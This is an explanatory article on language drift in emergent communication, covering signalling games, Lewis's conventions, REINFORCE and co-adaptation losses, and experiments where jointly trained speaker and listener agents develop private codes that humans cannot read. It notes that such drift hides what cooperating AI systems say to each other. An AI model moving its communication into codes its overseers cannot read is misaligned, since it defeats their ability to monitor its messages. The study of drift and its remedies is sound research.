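# How speakers and listeners trained together drift into private codes

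## Speakers, listeners and the kinds of language drift

Emergent communication is a branch of machine learning in which researchers give artificial agents a shared task and a channel for messages, and let training determine what the messages mean. Agents trained this way often solve the task very well with messages that no person can follow. When the agents start out with English or another human language and their messages move away from it, the change is called language drift. Drift matters to anyone who wants to read what cooperating AI systems write to each other, because the agents' score on the task can hold steady or rise while their messages lose their ordinary meaning. Most of the controlled experiments date from 2017 to 2023 and used recurrent networks, which read and write a sequence one item at a time. Those networks were tiny by present standards, but the field's vocabulary and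 measures come from these experiments.

Three outcomes of such training are easily confused: whether the partners succeed with each other, whether each succeeds with an unfamiliar agent, and whether a human can read the messages. Partners can score almost perfectly with each other and still fail on both of the other measures.

### One round of the game

The usual task is a signalling game, also known as a referential game. *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language* (Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman, 2020) used a version in which one agent, the speaker, sees two pictures and learns which is the target. The speaker then produces a message, a short string of words or word-like symbols. A second agent, the listener, sees the message and the same two pictures, without knowing which is the target, and picks one. Both agents get a reward of 1 if the listener picks the target and −1 if it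 picks the other picture, called the distractor. The pictures came from a set of 10,000 synthetic scenes in which characters named Mike and Jenny sit by fires, put up tents and run into bears.

The game has many variants, and some papers use the terms "sender" and "receiver" for the speaker and listener. Some variants have more distractors, and in others the listener reconstructs the target's attributes, such as shape and colour, instead of choosing it from a line-up. Some have no penalty for failure, as in *Emergent Natural Language with Communication Games for Improving Image Captioning Capabilities* (2025), where both agents get 1 for a correct choice and 0 otherwise. No variant has rules about what a word means, and a message is good if the listener then does the right thing.

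### Lewis and the idea of a convention

The game goes back to the philosopher David Lewis and his book *Convention* (1969). Lewis wanted to explain how words could have meanings by convention when nobody had ever agreed on them (the first such agreement would already have needed a language). He started with the coordination problem, a situation in which people want their actions to match and have more than one good way to match them.

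In *David Lewis on Convention*, Lepore and Stone work through the standard example of Paul Revere and the sexton of Boston's Old North Church. The sexton can see how the British are coming, and he hangs one lantern in the belfry if they are coming by land and two if by sea. Revere sees only the lanterns and must choose which defence to prepare. The reverse code would have worked just as well. Revere prepares the right defence if both men follow the same code, and the wrong one if they follow opposite codes. Once they share a code, neither has any reason to change his half of it alone.

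The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) sets out Lewis's full definition. Under it, a regularity in a population's behaviour is a convention if everyone conforms to it, everyone expects the others to conform, everyone prefers general conformity so long as nearly all the others conform, and some alternative regularity would have worked if people had settled on it. All of this must also be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Lewis's account is still arguably the received view in philosophy, according to *Convention for One Thought* (2026).

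The common-knowledge clause fits small neural networks poorly, since it would be a stretch to say they have beliefs about their partners' beliefs. Long before anyone applied the idea to networks, philosophers had attacked that clause and Lewis's demands on participants' self-understanding. Tyler Burge imagined an isolated society whose members believe, as a matter of religion, that theirs is the only possible language. He argued that their language is still conventional because it arose by historical accident and they could have learned a different one with about the same effort. Trained agents seem to meet that weaker test, because their code is learned and another code would have earned the same reward. Lepore and Stone treat the honeybee's waggle dance, by contrast, as probably innate and so outside Lewis's account.

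English is also a convention in this sense. A convention is private when few share it, and after joint training the speaker and listener may be the only two who do. An outside reader (a human or model that took no part in the training) interprets the message using the conventions of English, and may get nothing from it or something different from what the listener got.

### How each side learns

The speaker usually learns by reinforcement learning, that is, by trying messages and adjusting to the reward. The most common method is a policy-gradient rule called REINFORCE. Write $x$ for what the speaker observes, $m$ for the message, $R$ for the reward, and $\pi_\theta(m \mid x)$ for the probability that a speaker with weights $\theta$ produces $m$ on seeing $x$. The gradient of the speaker's loss is then

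$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\,R\;\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(m \mid x)\,\right]$$

Training moves the weights a small step against this gradient. A message that earned a positive reward becomes more probable the next time the speaker sees something similar, and one that earned a negative reward becomes less probable. A reward of zero leaves the weights unchanged, and since *Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication* (2026) gives failed rounds a reward of 0, its speaker gets no update from them. The gradient estimate is noisy, so researchers use large batches and subtract a baseline such as the average reward. They often add a term that keeps the speaker's choices varied, so that it keeps exploring.

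For a message of several words, $\log \pi_\theta(m \mid x)$ is the sum of its words' log probabilities, and the same $R$ multiplies each one. A useless word in a successful message therefore gets the same credit as the word that made the message succeed.

The listener has an easier problem. After each round the training program knows which picture was the target, so it can give the listener the correct answer. This is supervised learning, and the usual loss is the cross-entropy, $-\log \rho_\phi(t \mid m)$, where $\rho_\phi(t \mid m)$ is the probability that a listener with weights $\phi$ gave to the true target $t$ after reading the message $m$. Rita, Michel and colleagues (2024) explain in *Language Evolution with Deep Learning* that the speaker can't learn the same way because its message is a string of discrete symbols, and training can't pass the listener's error back through a discrete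 choice as it can through the layers of a single network. Mathematical tricks, most commonly the Gumbel-softmax, get round this, but they train the two agents as if they were, in the chapter's phrase, "mentally connected".

The division of labour is common but not universal. *Emergence of Linguistic Communication from Referential Games with Symbolic and Pixel Input* (2018) trained both agents with REINFORCE. *NeLLCom-Lex* (2025) did the same after a supervised phase in which each agent learned alone.

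The supervised listener trains on the speaker's own messages, each paired with the picture it was about. If the speaker has started to write "tree" for pictures with a lot of bare ground in them, the listener learns to associate "tree" with bare ground, because its training has no separate source for what words mean. A listener that keeps learning this way while the speaker learns is a joint listener. Researchers can instead use a fixed listener, which they train beforehand and then freeze.

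### Starting from nothing and starting from English

*Towards More Human-Like AI Communication* (Brandizzi, 2023), a review, divides the field by what the agents have learned before they are trained together. In one branch they have learned nothing, so the networks start with random weights and the symbols have no prior meaning. Lazaridou and colleagues, for example, gave such a speaker 100 symbols and messages ten symbols long. A pair like this has no human language to drift from. Its code is private from the first successful round, and the interesting questions are whether the code has any structure and whether another agent could learn it.

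In the other branch, the speaker learns a human language from data before it plays for reward. Lazaridou and colleagues pretrained their speaker as an image captioner, with a vocabulary of 2,685 English words, and then fine-tuned it on the listener's reward. *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (2019) used translation. One pretrained agent turns a French sentence into English, another turns the English into German, and policy-gradient training then tunes both on the whole French-to-German translation. The message is the intermediate English, which starts out as real English but may not stay that way during tuning. In *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning*, Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020) argue that training agents only for task completion gives them no incentive to preserve the language they began with.

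Drift is a defect only if someone outside the pair needs to read the messages, and some researchers use these agents because their language is free to drift. *Factors Influencing the Emergence of Dependency Length Minimization in Neural Agent Simulations* (2026) teaches agents an artificial language, then lets the language change under REINFORCE training to see whether the changes resemble those in human languages.

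### Three kinds of drift, and how to measure them

Lazaridou and colleagues sorted drift from human language into three kinds, and most later work uses their terms or close relatives of them.

Structural drift is loss of fluency or grammar. One of their fine-tuned speakers described a scene with "it is camping camping" and kept repeating the last word. Lu and colleagues cite a milder case from earlier work on dialogue agents, in which "is it a cat?" became "is cat?". Structural drift is measured by the log probability of the message under a language model trained on ordinary English, without access to the picture. The repetitive speaker's messages averaged −442, compared with about −9 for the captioner before fine-tuning.

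That is a huge difference, though some of it is probably due to length. A log probability is a sum with one term per word and no term above zero, so every extra word lowers the total, grammatical or not. In the French–English–German experiment, the messages grew so long during fine-tuning that the researchers had to cap their length. The measure also gives low scores to unusual sentences that are good English, and it doesn't penalize fluent but false descriptions, because the language model has no access to the picture.

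Semantic drift occurs when a message no longer literally describes what it is used to refer to. For example, "The tent is in the tree" is grammatical English, but the speaker that produced it had started using "tree" to mean the ground. In the translation experiment, "an old teaching" came to mean an old man. Researchers can measure semantic drift by the log probability that a captioning model assigns to the message when given the target picture. They can also count the words, or three-word sequences, that the message shares with captions people wrote for the picture. For translation games, they mostly use BLEU, a standard score based on the same kind of overlap.

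Neither approach measures meaning alone. A captioning model gives low probability to bad grammar as well as to bad descriptions, so the "camping" speaker did terribly on this measure too. Overlap counts assume, as Lazaridou and colleagues state, that the reference captions cover everything true of the picture, so a correct remark about something no annotator mentioned counts as drift. Counting single words also ignores their order, so "the bear is scared of Mike" would be a perfect match for "Mike is scared of the bear", a real caption from the dataset.

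Drift can be measured exactly in an artificial language because, unlike English, it can have a fixed table that assigns one word to each meaning. Lu and colleagues built such a language for objects with five properties, each with five possible values, and assigned one word to each of the 25 values. Their language score is the share of positions at which the speaker uses the assigned word, and their task score is the share of properties that the listener recovers. A high task score with a low language score shows that the pair has drifted.

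Pragmatic drift is a gap between how the trained listener and a human interpret a message, and it can exist when the message is both fluent and true. In the example from Lazaridou and colleagues the speaker wrote "Mike has a hat". Mike had a hat in both pictures. A human could only guess, yet the joint listener picked the target. The two agents had evidently come to use the sentence for something more than it says, perhaps that the hat was yellow, perhaps something about the brightness of the pixels. (Lu and colleagues list a different third kind, "functional drift", in which the words lead to unexpected actions, as when an agent agrees to one trade and then carries out another.)

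Neither a language model's score nor a comparison with captions will reveal this, because neither takes the distractor into account. Lazaridou and colleagues therefore subtracted a human's accuracy from the trained listener's accuracy on the same speaker's messages. The difference was close to one half for a speaker trained from scratch, whose listener was almost always right while people did no better than chance.

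This difference in accuracy is a rough proxy for pragmatic drift. It also reflects skill, since humans are sometimes better at the game than the network. When the speaker only chose among human-written captions, people scored 92% and the joint listener 88%, a difference of −4 points. A difference of zero therefore doesn't mean that the two interpret the messages alike. They can reach the same accuracy by being right about different pictures, or about the same picture for different reasons. The number also includes any structural and semantic drift, so it isolates pragmatic drift only when the messages are already known to be fluent and true. Nor does it show what the private convention is, though a different kind of test can help with that. Brandizzi recounts a 2018 experiment in which Bouchacourt and Baroni fed trained agents images of pure noise and found that the agents still succeeded,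 which suggests that their code had been about low-level features of the images rather than the objects in them.

The measure is also expensive because it needs human judges. Lazaridou and colleagues collected 400 human judgements per speaker, and mixed the output of similar speakers so that annotators would not adapt to any one of them. Recent work sometimes uses a large model instead of people. *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication* (2025) used GPT-5-mini as the listener in some tests, citing an earlier finding that large multimodal models do about as well as people at the task. For the reason just given, a model can match people's accuracy without interpreting messages as they do, so it still needs occasional checks against human listeners.

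### Two possible causes

The three measures record that messages have moved. They are silent on why, and there are two candidate explanations, which call for different remedies.

One cause of drift is that the reward $R$ contains no term for grammar, truth or how a human would read the message, so the speaker's messages can change in any way that keeps $R$ high. This would happen even if the listener were frozen. A frozen network may well respond to "camping camping camping" just as it does to a proper sentence, and it will have quirks of its own that the speaker can learn to exploit. If this is the main cause, the fix is to add legibility to the objective.

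The other cause is the listener's adaptation. A listener trained on human captions and then frozen keeps rewarding roughly the usage it learned, whereas a listener trained jointly with the speaker can learn a new usage as soon as the speaker happens to produce it, and that usage then earns reward. Lazaridou and colleagues attribute pragmatic drift to this. *Automated Semantic Rules Detection (ASRD) for Emergent Communication Interpretation* (2026) calls extreme co-adaptation (each agent changing to fit its particular partner) common when a single pair trains alone, and for that reason trained its own agents in a population of ten speakers and ten listeners. If adaptation is the main cause, then freezing the listener or varying the partners should help even though the reward still takes no account of English.

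The listener's adaptation and optimising a reward that doesn't depend on legibility can both cause drift in the same run, and they may contribute unequally to each kind. Repetition and broken grammar look like what such a reward would allow. "Mike has a hat" is harder to explain without a listener that learned along with the speaker. Experiments that change one factor and hold the other fixed could show how much of the drift comes from each.

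## How joint training produces a private code

A pair of agents that starts from nothing has to settle on some code, and many codes would serve equally well. Suppose there are $n$ objects and $n$ messages. A code is perfect if the speaker uses a different message for each object and the listener maps every message back to the right one. The speaker can use any of the $n$ messages for the first object, any of the remaining $n-1$ for the second, and so on, which makes

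$$n! = n \times (n-1) \times \dots \times 1$$

perfect codes. All of them earn the same reward, because the reward depends only on which object the listener picks. With two objects there are two perfect codes, as *Compositional Understanding in Signaling Games* (2025) sets out, like the two lantern codes that Revere and the sexton could have used. With ten objects there are 3,628,800.

Luck determines which code a pair develops. In a simple model, the speaker has an urn for each object, filled with balls that stand for messages. The speaker draws a ball to choose its message. Each success adds another ball of the same kind to that urn and changes the listener's urns too. The first few successes are accidents, but they make the same messages more likely to be drawn again.

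Suppose a speaker is matched with a listener from a pair that trained separately, and each pair was equally likely to end up with any of the perfect codes. Any message the speaker sends is then equally likely to stand for any of the $n$ objects in the listener's code, so the two succeed $1/n$ of the time on average, the same as guessing. Success rates vary widely around this average. With two objects, the speaker and listener either always understand each other or never do. With three, their codes can line up in six equally likely ways. They get all three objects right in one of these, one object right in three, and none right in two. The mean and standard deviation of the success rate are both one third.

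Cope and Schoots (2021), in *Learning to Communicate with Strangers via Channel Randomisation Methods*, tested a similar case. They trained six agents separately, each as both speaker and listener, until every agent communicated perfectly about three possible observations using five symbols. Then they paired different agents in 30 combinations. These pairs got 39% right, with a spread of 32 points.

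Before the test round in Cope and Schoots's game, the speaker and listener looked at the observations together while the speaker sent a symbol for each. A listener could in principle have used this step to learn a stranger's code. But when the researchers exposed the agents to randomly generated codes, the agents did not adapt to them as either speakers or listeners. Each agent had its own code stored in its weights, which was enough to earn full reward with a familiar partner.

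The same problem arises outside language. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) gives the example of robots that avoid collisions by swerving left or right. Each training run settles on one side at random, so robots from different runs crash half the time. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, made success with independently trained partners a separate research problem. *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) describes the usual test, cross-play, in which researchers recombine agents from separate runs. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) still gives much the same explanation, tracing the difficulty to tasks with several optimal joint policies that are equivalent but incompatible.

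The $1/n$ figure is an idealisation. Two networks with the same architecture and the same image features might tend towards the same codes, and strangers would then do somewhat better than chance. Spare messages also complicate the count. With five symbols for three observations, a speaker has $5 \times 4 \times 3 = 60$ unambiguous codes to choose from, and a stranger may send the listener a symbol that the listener's own partner never used.

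Agents pretrained on English already share one of the many possible codes when joint training starts. The counting argument shows that other codes would earn as much reward, but it doesn't explain why a pair would switch to one of them.

### How a small lean becomes a convention

In a simple example, two pictures show Jenny in a field and differ only in the color of her ball, which is yellow in picture Y and green in picture G. The speaker has two captions available, "Jenny has a ball" (caption 1) and "Jenny is outside" (caption 2). Both are true of both pictures, so a person who reads either one can only guess which picture it describes. After pretraining, the speaker uses caption 1 with probability 0.55 for Y and 0.45 for G, perhaps because of a chance pattern in the captions it learned from.

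A joint listener trains on this speaker's messages. If each picture is the target half the time, Bayes' rule gives the odds that it will learn:

$$P(\text{Y} \mid \text{caption 1}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.55}{0.5 \times 0.55 + 0.5 \times 0.45} = 0.55$$

By the same calculation, caption 2 now points to G with probability 0.55. So when the target is Y, caption 1 succeeds 55% of the time, compared with 45% for caption 2. Reinforcement learning makes the speaker more likely to use caption 1 for Y and caption 2 for G. Suppose both probabilities rise to 0.60. Once the listener learns the new odds, the gap between the captions' success rates grows from 10 points to 20, so the next update shifts the speaker more strongly.

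The table shows the pair at each stage, assuming that the listener has fully adapted to the speaker by then and picks each picture with a probability equal to its chance of being the one the speaker meant.

| Speaker's probability of caption 1 for Y (and caption 2 for G) | Success with the joint listener | Success with a human |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.505 | 0.5 |
| 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.5 |
| 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.5 |
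| 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.5 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.5 |

By the end, "Jenny has a ball" means that the ball is yellow, but only to these two agents. Every message was fluent and true, so this is pure pragmatic drift, and it would explain cases like "Mike has a hat". If the speaker had started at 0.45 instead of 0.55, the pair would have reached the opposite convention with the same perfect score.

The feedback is easy to see in symbols. Write $s$ for the speaker's probability of using caption 1 for Y and caption 2 for G, and $l$ for the listener's probability of choosing Y after caption 1 and G after caption 2. The success rate $J$ and its slopes are

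$$J = s\,l + (1-s)(1-l), \qquad \frac{\partial J}{\partial s} = 2l - 1, \qquad \frac{\partial J}{\partial l} = 2s - 1$$

For both speaker and listener, the push depends only on the other's lean. If both are at exactly one half, the average push on each is zero, but any small departure from one half grows.

If the listener is fixed and reads the captions as English, $l$ stays at one half, so the slope for the speaker is zero whatever the speaker's lean. Lucky guesses in individual rounds still shift the speaker's lean, but the listener doesn't adapt to these shifts, so they don't raise the average reward.

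A real frozen listener will rarely choose between the two pictures with exactly equal probability. Suppose it chooses Y after caption 1 with probability 0.53. The speaker will then drift until it always uses caption 1 for Y. If the listener samples its choices, the success rate still can't rise above 0.53, because freezing keeps the listener's probabilities fixed. If it always takes the likelier picture instead, a probability of 0.53 is enough for a perfect score.

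### Where English already separates the objects

Suppose the speaker can also produce "Jenny has a yellow ball". A listener pretrained on human captions might choose Y 95% of the time after reading it, compared with 55% after caption 1. The rule that produced the private convention now makes the speaker use the English caption more often, because it earns a higher reward. Joint training alone therefore doesn't push the pair away from English when English already separates the objects.

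Jacob, Lewis and Andreas (2021), in *Multitasking Inhibits Semantic Drift*, worked this out for a game whose two messages have different ordinary meanings. One agent sees a shape and sends "push red" or "push blue", and the other pushes a button. The equations are the same as those above up to a constant factor, but $s$ and $l$ are now how often each agent uses the messages in their ordinary sense. In the limit of very small training steps, the sum of the two leans, $(s - \tfrac12) + (l - \tfrac12)$, grows exponentially while the difference between them shrinks toward zero. The pair therefore ends up with English if $s + l > 1$ initially, and with the reversed code if $s + l < 1$.

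A listener that starts out following "push red" correctly 70% of the time will end up using the reversed code if its speaker starts out correct only 20% of the time, because $0.7 + 0.2$ is less than 1. If the speaker starts at 40%, it will end up using English. If both agents start above 50%, as competent pretrained agents would, this model predicts no drift.

Pretrained agents still drift, and the most obvious possible cause is ambiguity. A captioning model learns to describe one picture at a time, so it isn't trained to mention what distinguishes that picture from another. If the speaker produces "Jenny has a yellow ball" only once in a thousand rounds, REINFORCE can seldom reward it, and the agents may settle on a convention for the two vague captions before that happens.

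The pair can also change the meanings of words the game doesn't need. If no picture contains a snowman, using "snowman" in its English sense earns no reward, and the pair can give the word a new use without losing any. Noise in the policy-gradient estimates can also cause drift. A run of unlucky rounds can move a weak preference for English across the line $s + l = 1$, after which the average update points away from English.

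Forgetting can also cause drift. A network stores all its words in one set of weights, so an update that improves play on the current pictures can disturb words that haven't come up in the game for some time. During pretraining, human captions would have corrected the damage, but joint training doesn't include any.

Jacob and colleagues' model captures what happens after a weak start, but it can't represent unused words or forgetting. Each agent has a single parameter, which, as they point out, builds in the assumption that different messages should trigger different actions.

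### The best listener and the two parts of the loss

Rita, Pietquin and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Communication*, analysed joint training for any number of objects and messages. In their main case the listener has to reconstruct the object. An object $x$ turns up with probability $p(x)$, and both agents minimise the listener's usual cross-entropy loss, averaged over objects and messages:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{x,m}\left[\log \rho_\phi(x \mid m)\right]$$

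The probability that $x$ and $m$ occur together is $p(x)\,\pi_\theta(m \mid x)$. Bayes' rule allows the same quantity to be written as $\pi_\theta(m)\,\rho^*(x \mid m)$, where $\pi_\theta(m)$ is how often the speaker sends $m$ overall and

$$\rho^*(x \mid m) = \frac{p(x)\,\pi_\theta(m \mid x)}{\sum_{x'} p(x')\,\pi_\theta(m \mid x')}$$

This is the speaker's Bayesian posterior, the probability of each object for someone who knows exactly how this speaker uses its messages. For any one message, the loss is the cross-entropy between $\rho^*$ and the listener's own probabilities $\rho_\phi$. By Gibbs' inequality, cross-entropy is smallest when the two distributions are equal, so the best possible listener is $\rho^*$ itself, as with the 0.55 in Jenny's case. The formula contains only the frequencies of the objects and the speaker's habits, with no reference to English, so a listener improves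 by moving closer to those habits, whatever they are.

Adding and subtracting $\log \rho^*$ inside the loss splits it in two:

$$\mathcal{L} = \underbrace{\mathcal{H}(X \mid M)}_{\text{information}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{m}\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\!\left(\rho^*(\cdot \mid m)\,\|\,\rho_\phi(\cdot \mid m)\right)}_{\text{co-adaptation}}$$

The information term is the uncertainty about the object that remains even for a perfect listener. It is zero when every message refers to a single object, which is true of all $n!$ perfect codes, so the term is the same for English as for the others. The co-adaptation term uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how far the actual listener's probability distribution is from the best listener's.

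With Jenny's pictures, a person who gives each picture a probability of one half has a loss of 1 bit, using logarithms to base 2. When the speaker's lean is 0.55, the information term makes up 0.993 bits of that loss and the distance from the best listener makes up 0.007. When the convention is complete, the information term is zero, and the person's loss is still 1 bit, all of it distance from the best listener. The joint listener's loss has fallen from nearly 1 bit to zero. The co-adaptation term measures how private the code has become when it is computed for an outside reader instead of the trained listener.

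The listener's learning affects only the co-adaptation term of the loss, while the speaker's affects both terms. If the listener were perfect at every moment, the co-adaptation term would be zero and the speaker would only have to avoid ambiguity, which any of the perfect codes does. A listener that lags behind constrains the speaker further, because messages it can already interpret give a lower loss. By that reasoning, a slow listener pretrained on English should keep the speaker closer to English than a quick one would, and a fixed listener should keep it closest. Rita and colleagues did not test this, since their agents had no pretraining.

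### What happens to the two terms in training

The objects had six attributes with ten possible values each, which makes a million possible objects, and the agents trained on 4,000 of them. A message could contain up to ten symbols from a vocabulary of ten, more than enough for an unambiguous code. Computing the posterior exactly would have meant summing over all the objects, so the researchers estimated it by freezing the pair and training a fresh listener, the "probe", on the speaker's messages until it had learned them. The probe's remaining loss estimates the information term, and the original listener's loss minus the probe's estimates the co-adaptation term.

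The information loss fell quickly to about zero for both the training objects and new ones. The co-adaptation loss kept falling for the training objects but climbed for new ones. The speaker was thus producing distinguishable messages for objects it had never seen, and a listener with enough experience of that speaker could have decoded them. Its own partner had learned to decode messages about the training objects but little beyond them.

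To find out whether the co-adaptation term affects the speaker's language at all, Rita and colleagues changed its weight in the speaker's loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_\theta(\alpha) = (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{info}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{adapt}}, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 0.5$$

At $\alpha = 0.5$ the terms have equal weight, as in ordinary training. At $\alpha = 0$ only the information term trains the speaker, though the listener still learns as usual. To measure generalisation, the researchers taught a fresh listener the speaker's language using the training objects, then calculated the share of attributes it could recover in unseen objects. Generalisation rose by about 15 points as $\alpha$ went from 0 to 0.5.

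The experiment shows that the balance between the co-adaptation and information terms matters, but it doesn't completely isolate the effect of the co-adaptation term, because the weight on the information term falls from 1 to 0.5 over the same range. The researchers couldn't push the balance much further because training became unstable when the co-adaptation weight rose above 0.5. Their main hypothesis is that a speaker facing an untrained listener can match that listener's vague expectations most easily by sending messages that carry no information. A co-adaptation loss of zero therefore doesn't guarantee good communication, since a speaker that sends meaningless messages is perfectly matched with a listener that ignores every message.

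The "co-adaptation loss" measures the listener's distance from its optimum, so a high value means a poor fit. The name is confusing because agents are usually called highly co-adapted when they fit each other closely, which is when this loss is low. The weighting experiment suggests that including the term in the speaker's loss is useful, since it favours messages that a listener still in training can learn. The harm comes from overfitting, when the term becomes very small on the training objects but stays large on all others. Removing the term from the speaker's loss, which might seem like the remedy from the name alone, made the language generalise worse in this experiment.

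Most of the overfitting seems to come from the listener. Ordinary joint training gave a generalisation score of 58%. Weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, raised it to 72% when applied to the listener but only to 62% when applied to the speaker. Combining weight decay on the listener with the removal of a normalisation layer gave 87%, and repeatedly resetting the listener did better still. For the milder methods, though, the score is only loosely related to the measured overfitting. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, raised the score to 64% without reducing the co-adaptation loss on new objects.

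These scores measure how well a language extends to new objects and how well a new listener can learn it, but not whether a person can read it. A code that generalises to 87% of unseen attributes may have a regular structure that another network can learn from examples, but a person who reads one of its ten-symbol strings will still not understand it.

### What a private convention can encode

The object in a private code may be something a person wouldn't think to mention. The loss split shows why when it is adapted to the game in which the listener chooses from a line-up. Rita and colleagues work out that the information term then becomes the uncertainty about the target's position given the message *and the pictures on display*. With two pictures, one bit is enough to identify the target, and any property in which the pictures differ will supply that bit.

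Bouchacourt and Baroni (2018), in *How agents see things*, looked inside agents trained on such a game to see what information they were using. The speaker and listener saw photographs of two different concepts, drawn from a set of 463, and the speaker sent a single symbol from a vocabulary of 100. In one version, both agents saw the same two photographs. In the other, they saw different photographs of the same two concepts, such as two different pictures of a beaver. The second version was supposed to force the agents to communicate about the concepts.

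The researchers measured how similar each pair of images was in each agent's network, then correlated one agent's similarities with the other's and with those of the original image features. In successful runs of the same-photograph game, the speaker's and listener's similarities correlated at 0.98 with each other but at only 0.33 with those of the input. Two photographs of avocados had a similarity of 0.82 in the input, but −0.27 for the speaker and −0.59 for the listener. Both agents represented a cabin in a field and a telephone as nearly identical, with a similarity of about 0.95, compared with 0.02 in the input.

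The agents' representations of images of the same concept became less alike, with average similarity falling from 1.94 to 0.57 on a standardised scale. This is evidence against the idea that the representations moved away from the input partly because agents that never have to tell one dog from another stop registering the differences between dogs. That should have made the representations of images of the same concept more alike.

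In the noise test mentioned earlier, the researchers replaced the image features with vectors of random numbers. Agents trained on shared photographs still picked the target 95% of the time, and agents trained on different photographs did so 87% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. When the researchers swapped which of two noise vectors was the target, the speaker's most probable symbol changed in more than 99% of cases. The symbols evidently expressed a comparison between the two inputs, a bit like "the larger one", which can refer to a mouse in one round and a house in the next. An outside reader who looked for a feature shared by all of a symbol's targets would therefore miss the comparison.

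Bouchacourt and Baroni conclude that the agents hadn't extracted any concept-level information, which seems slightly too strong for the second version of the game. Agents trained on different photographs scored 83% on new ones. Since the two agents shared no image, they must have used something that photographs of the same concept tend to have in common, even if only a typical colour or background. Their representations still correlated at only about 0.4 with the input. The noise results show that the agents could succeed without concepts, but not that concepts played no part when they looked at real photographs.

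"Low-level" needs some care here, because the agents received features from a pretrained, frozen image-recognition network and never saw pixels. Their private convention was about patterns in a list of 4,096 numbers. Using such features is common, and *Mutual influence between language and perception in multi-agent communication games* (2021) notes that studies of this kind can show how a code relates to the agents' input but not how it relates to their visual perception.

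Agents that learn to see from raw pixels can end up with equally narrow codes. *Emergence of Linguistic Communication from Referential Games with Symbolic and Pixel Input* found that its agents' codes overfitted the particular game situation and became "specialized ad-hoc naming conventions". *The emergence of visual semantics through communication games* (2021) compares such a code to a hash, a short string that a computer calculates from a file to distinguish it from other files without describing its contents. Its game had a line-up of 128 images. Picking one of 128 takes seven bits, compared with one bit for picking between two, and a hash can supply all seven.

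## What happens when a pretrained speaker and listener are trained together

Drift is easy to measure in a translation game because every message has a human-written counterpart. In *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, Lee, Cho and Kiela pretrained both agents in a French–English–German game on transcripts of TED talks. The game itself used captions of about 30,000 pictures, so the agents had to adapt to a new kind of text as well as to each other.

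In each round, the speaker turned a French caption into an English message $m$, and the listener turned $m$ into German. The listener kept learning from the correct German caption $g$, so it was a joint listener. The speaker learned by REINFORCE from the reward

$$R = \log p_{\text{listener}}(g \mid m)$$

which is high when the message makes the correct German caption probable. The reward never involved the human English captions, which the researchers kept for scoring the messages. They scored both languages with BLEU, on a scale of 0 to 100. German BLEU shows how well the pair did the task, and English BLEU shows how close the messages stayed to what a person would have written.

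Lu and colleagues later ran the same game with their own code settings and trained the speaker differently, with the Gumbel-softmax trick. The table gives both sets of results. "Capped" means a message could be no longer than the French caption.

| Agents that learn during the game | German, Lee and colleagues | English, Lee and colleagues | German, Lu and colleagues | English, Lu and colleagues |
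|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 16.30 | 27.18 | 15.68 | 29.39 |
| Listener only | 22.37 | 27.18 | 22.02 | 29.39 |
| Both, capped | 24.51 | 12.38 | 26.94 | 23.41 |
| Both, uncapped | not reported | not reported | 27.11 | 14.50 |
| Speaker only | not tested | not tested | not tested | not tested |

In the original study, joint training raised German BLEU by 8.2 points and cut English BLEU by 14.8. Training the listener alone produced 6.1 points of the German gain. Letting the speaker change as well added only about 2 more points and caused the drop in English. Even that added gain is uncertain, because German BLEU in the joint condition had a standard deviation of 1.48 over three runs.

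The trade-off between German and English was better in the rerun. Leaving the speaker free to change raised the German score by about 5 points and lowered the English score by 6 points with the cap and 15 without it. Part of the uncapped loss came from padding, because the speaker had started ending its messages with a string of full stops.

With the cap in place, one speaker's English score fell by 15 points and the other's by 6, in nominally the same game with the same kind of jointly trained listener. The two speakers used different learning rules, and the rerun's learning rate was a hundredth of the original study's starting rate, so it's hard to say which setting mattered. But the task and its reward evidently don't determine by themselves how far the messages drift.

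### "Punk" for "child"

Some of the drifted messages contain words with new meanings. For a picture of a child sitting on a rock, one of the original speakers produced "a punk sitting sitting on on a broken", and the listener translated this into a correct German sentence about a child on a rock. This speaker used "punk" for 15 of the 35 human English captions in the development set that contain "child". Lee and colleagues found no training example that linked "punk" with children, so the pair must have acquired the usage during the game.

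The listener's translation of "punk" as *Kind* ("child") is the study's best sign that the listener adapted. A listener trained on English only from TED talks would have been unlikely to translate it that way, so the speaker would have received little reward for using the word. This evidence is indirect, because a frozen network can also have odd associations. The code was also poor in places. For a toddler eating a snack at a table, the message was "a punk sits sitting sitting next next a airline", and the German output described a child reading a book at a table.

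In other cases, the speaker seems to drop English words rather than give them new meanings. Lee and colleagues measured how often a speaker produced a word that the human translation contained. For "to", the rate was only 22% after plain joint training, compared with 62% for a speaker trained with the two extra rewards described below. For nouns, the difference was small, 38% against 43%. The listener can supply German grammar without much help from the English, so the speaker loses almost no reward by omitting "to" but may lose a lot by omitting a noun.

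### The task did not require the drift

Lee and colleagues then added two terms to the speaker's reward. The first was the message's log probability under an English language model, which is the usual measure of structural drift. The second used a model that matches captions to pictures, and it rewarded messages that fit the picture the French caption describes.

Adding a language model trained on Wikipedia articles to plain joint training raised English BLEU from 12.38 to 21.63 and German BLEU from 24.51 to 26.88. Adding the picture term as well brought them to 23.65 and 27.87. With the picture term and a language model trained on picture captions instead, English reached 26.24, a point below the speaker's starting score, and German stayed at 27.86. The picture term alone raised English only to 14.20, but it raised German to 26.23.

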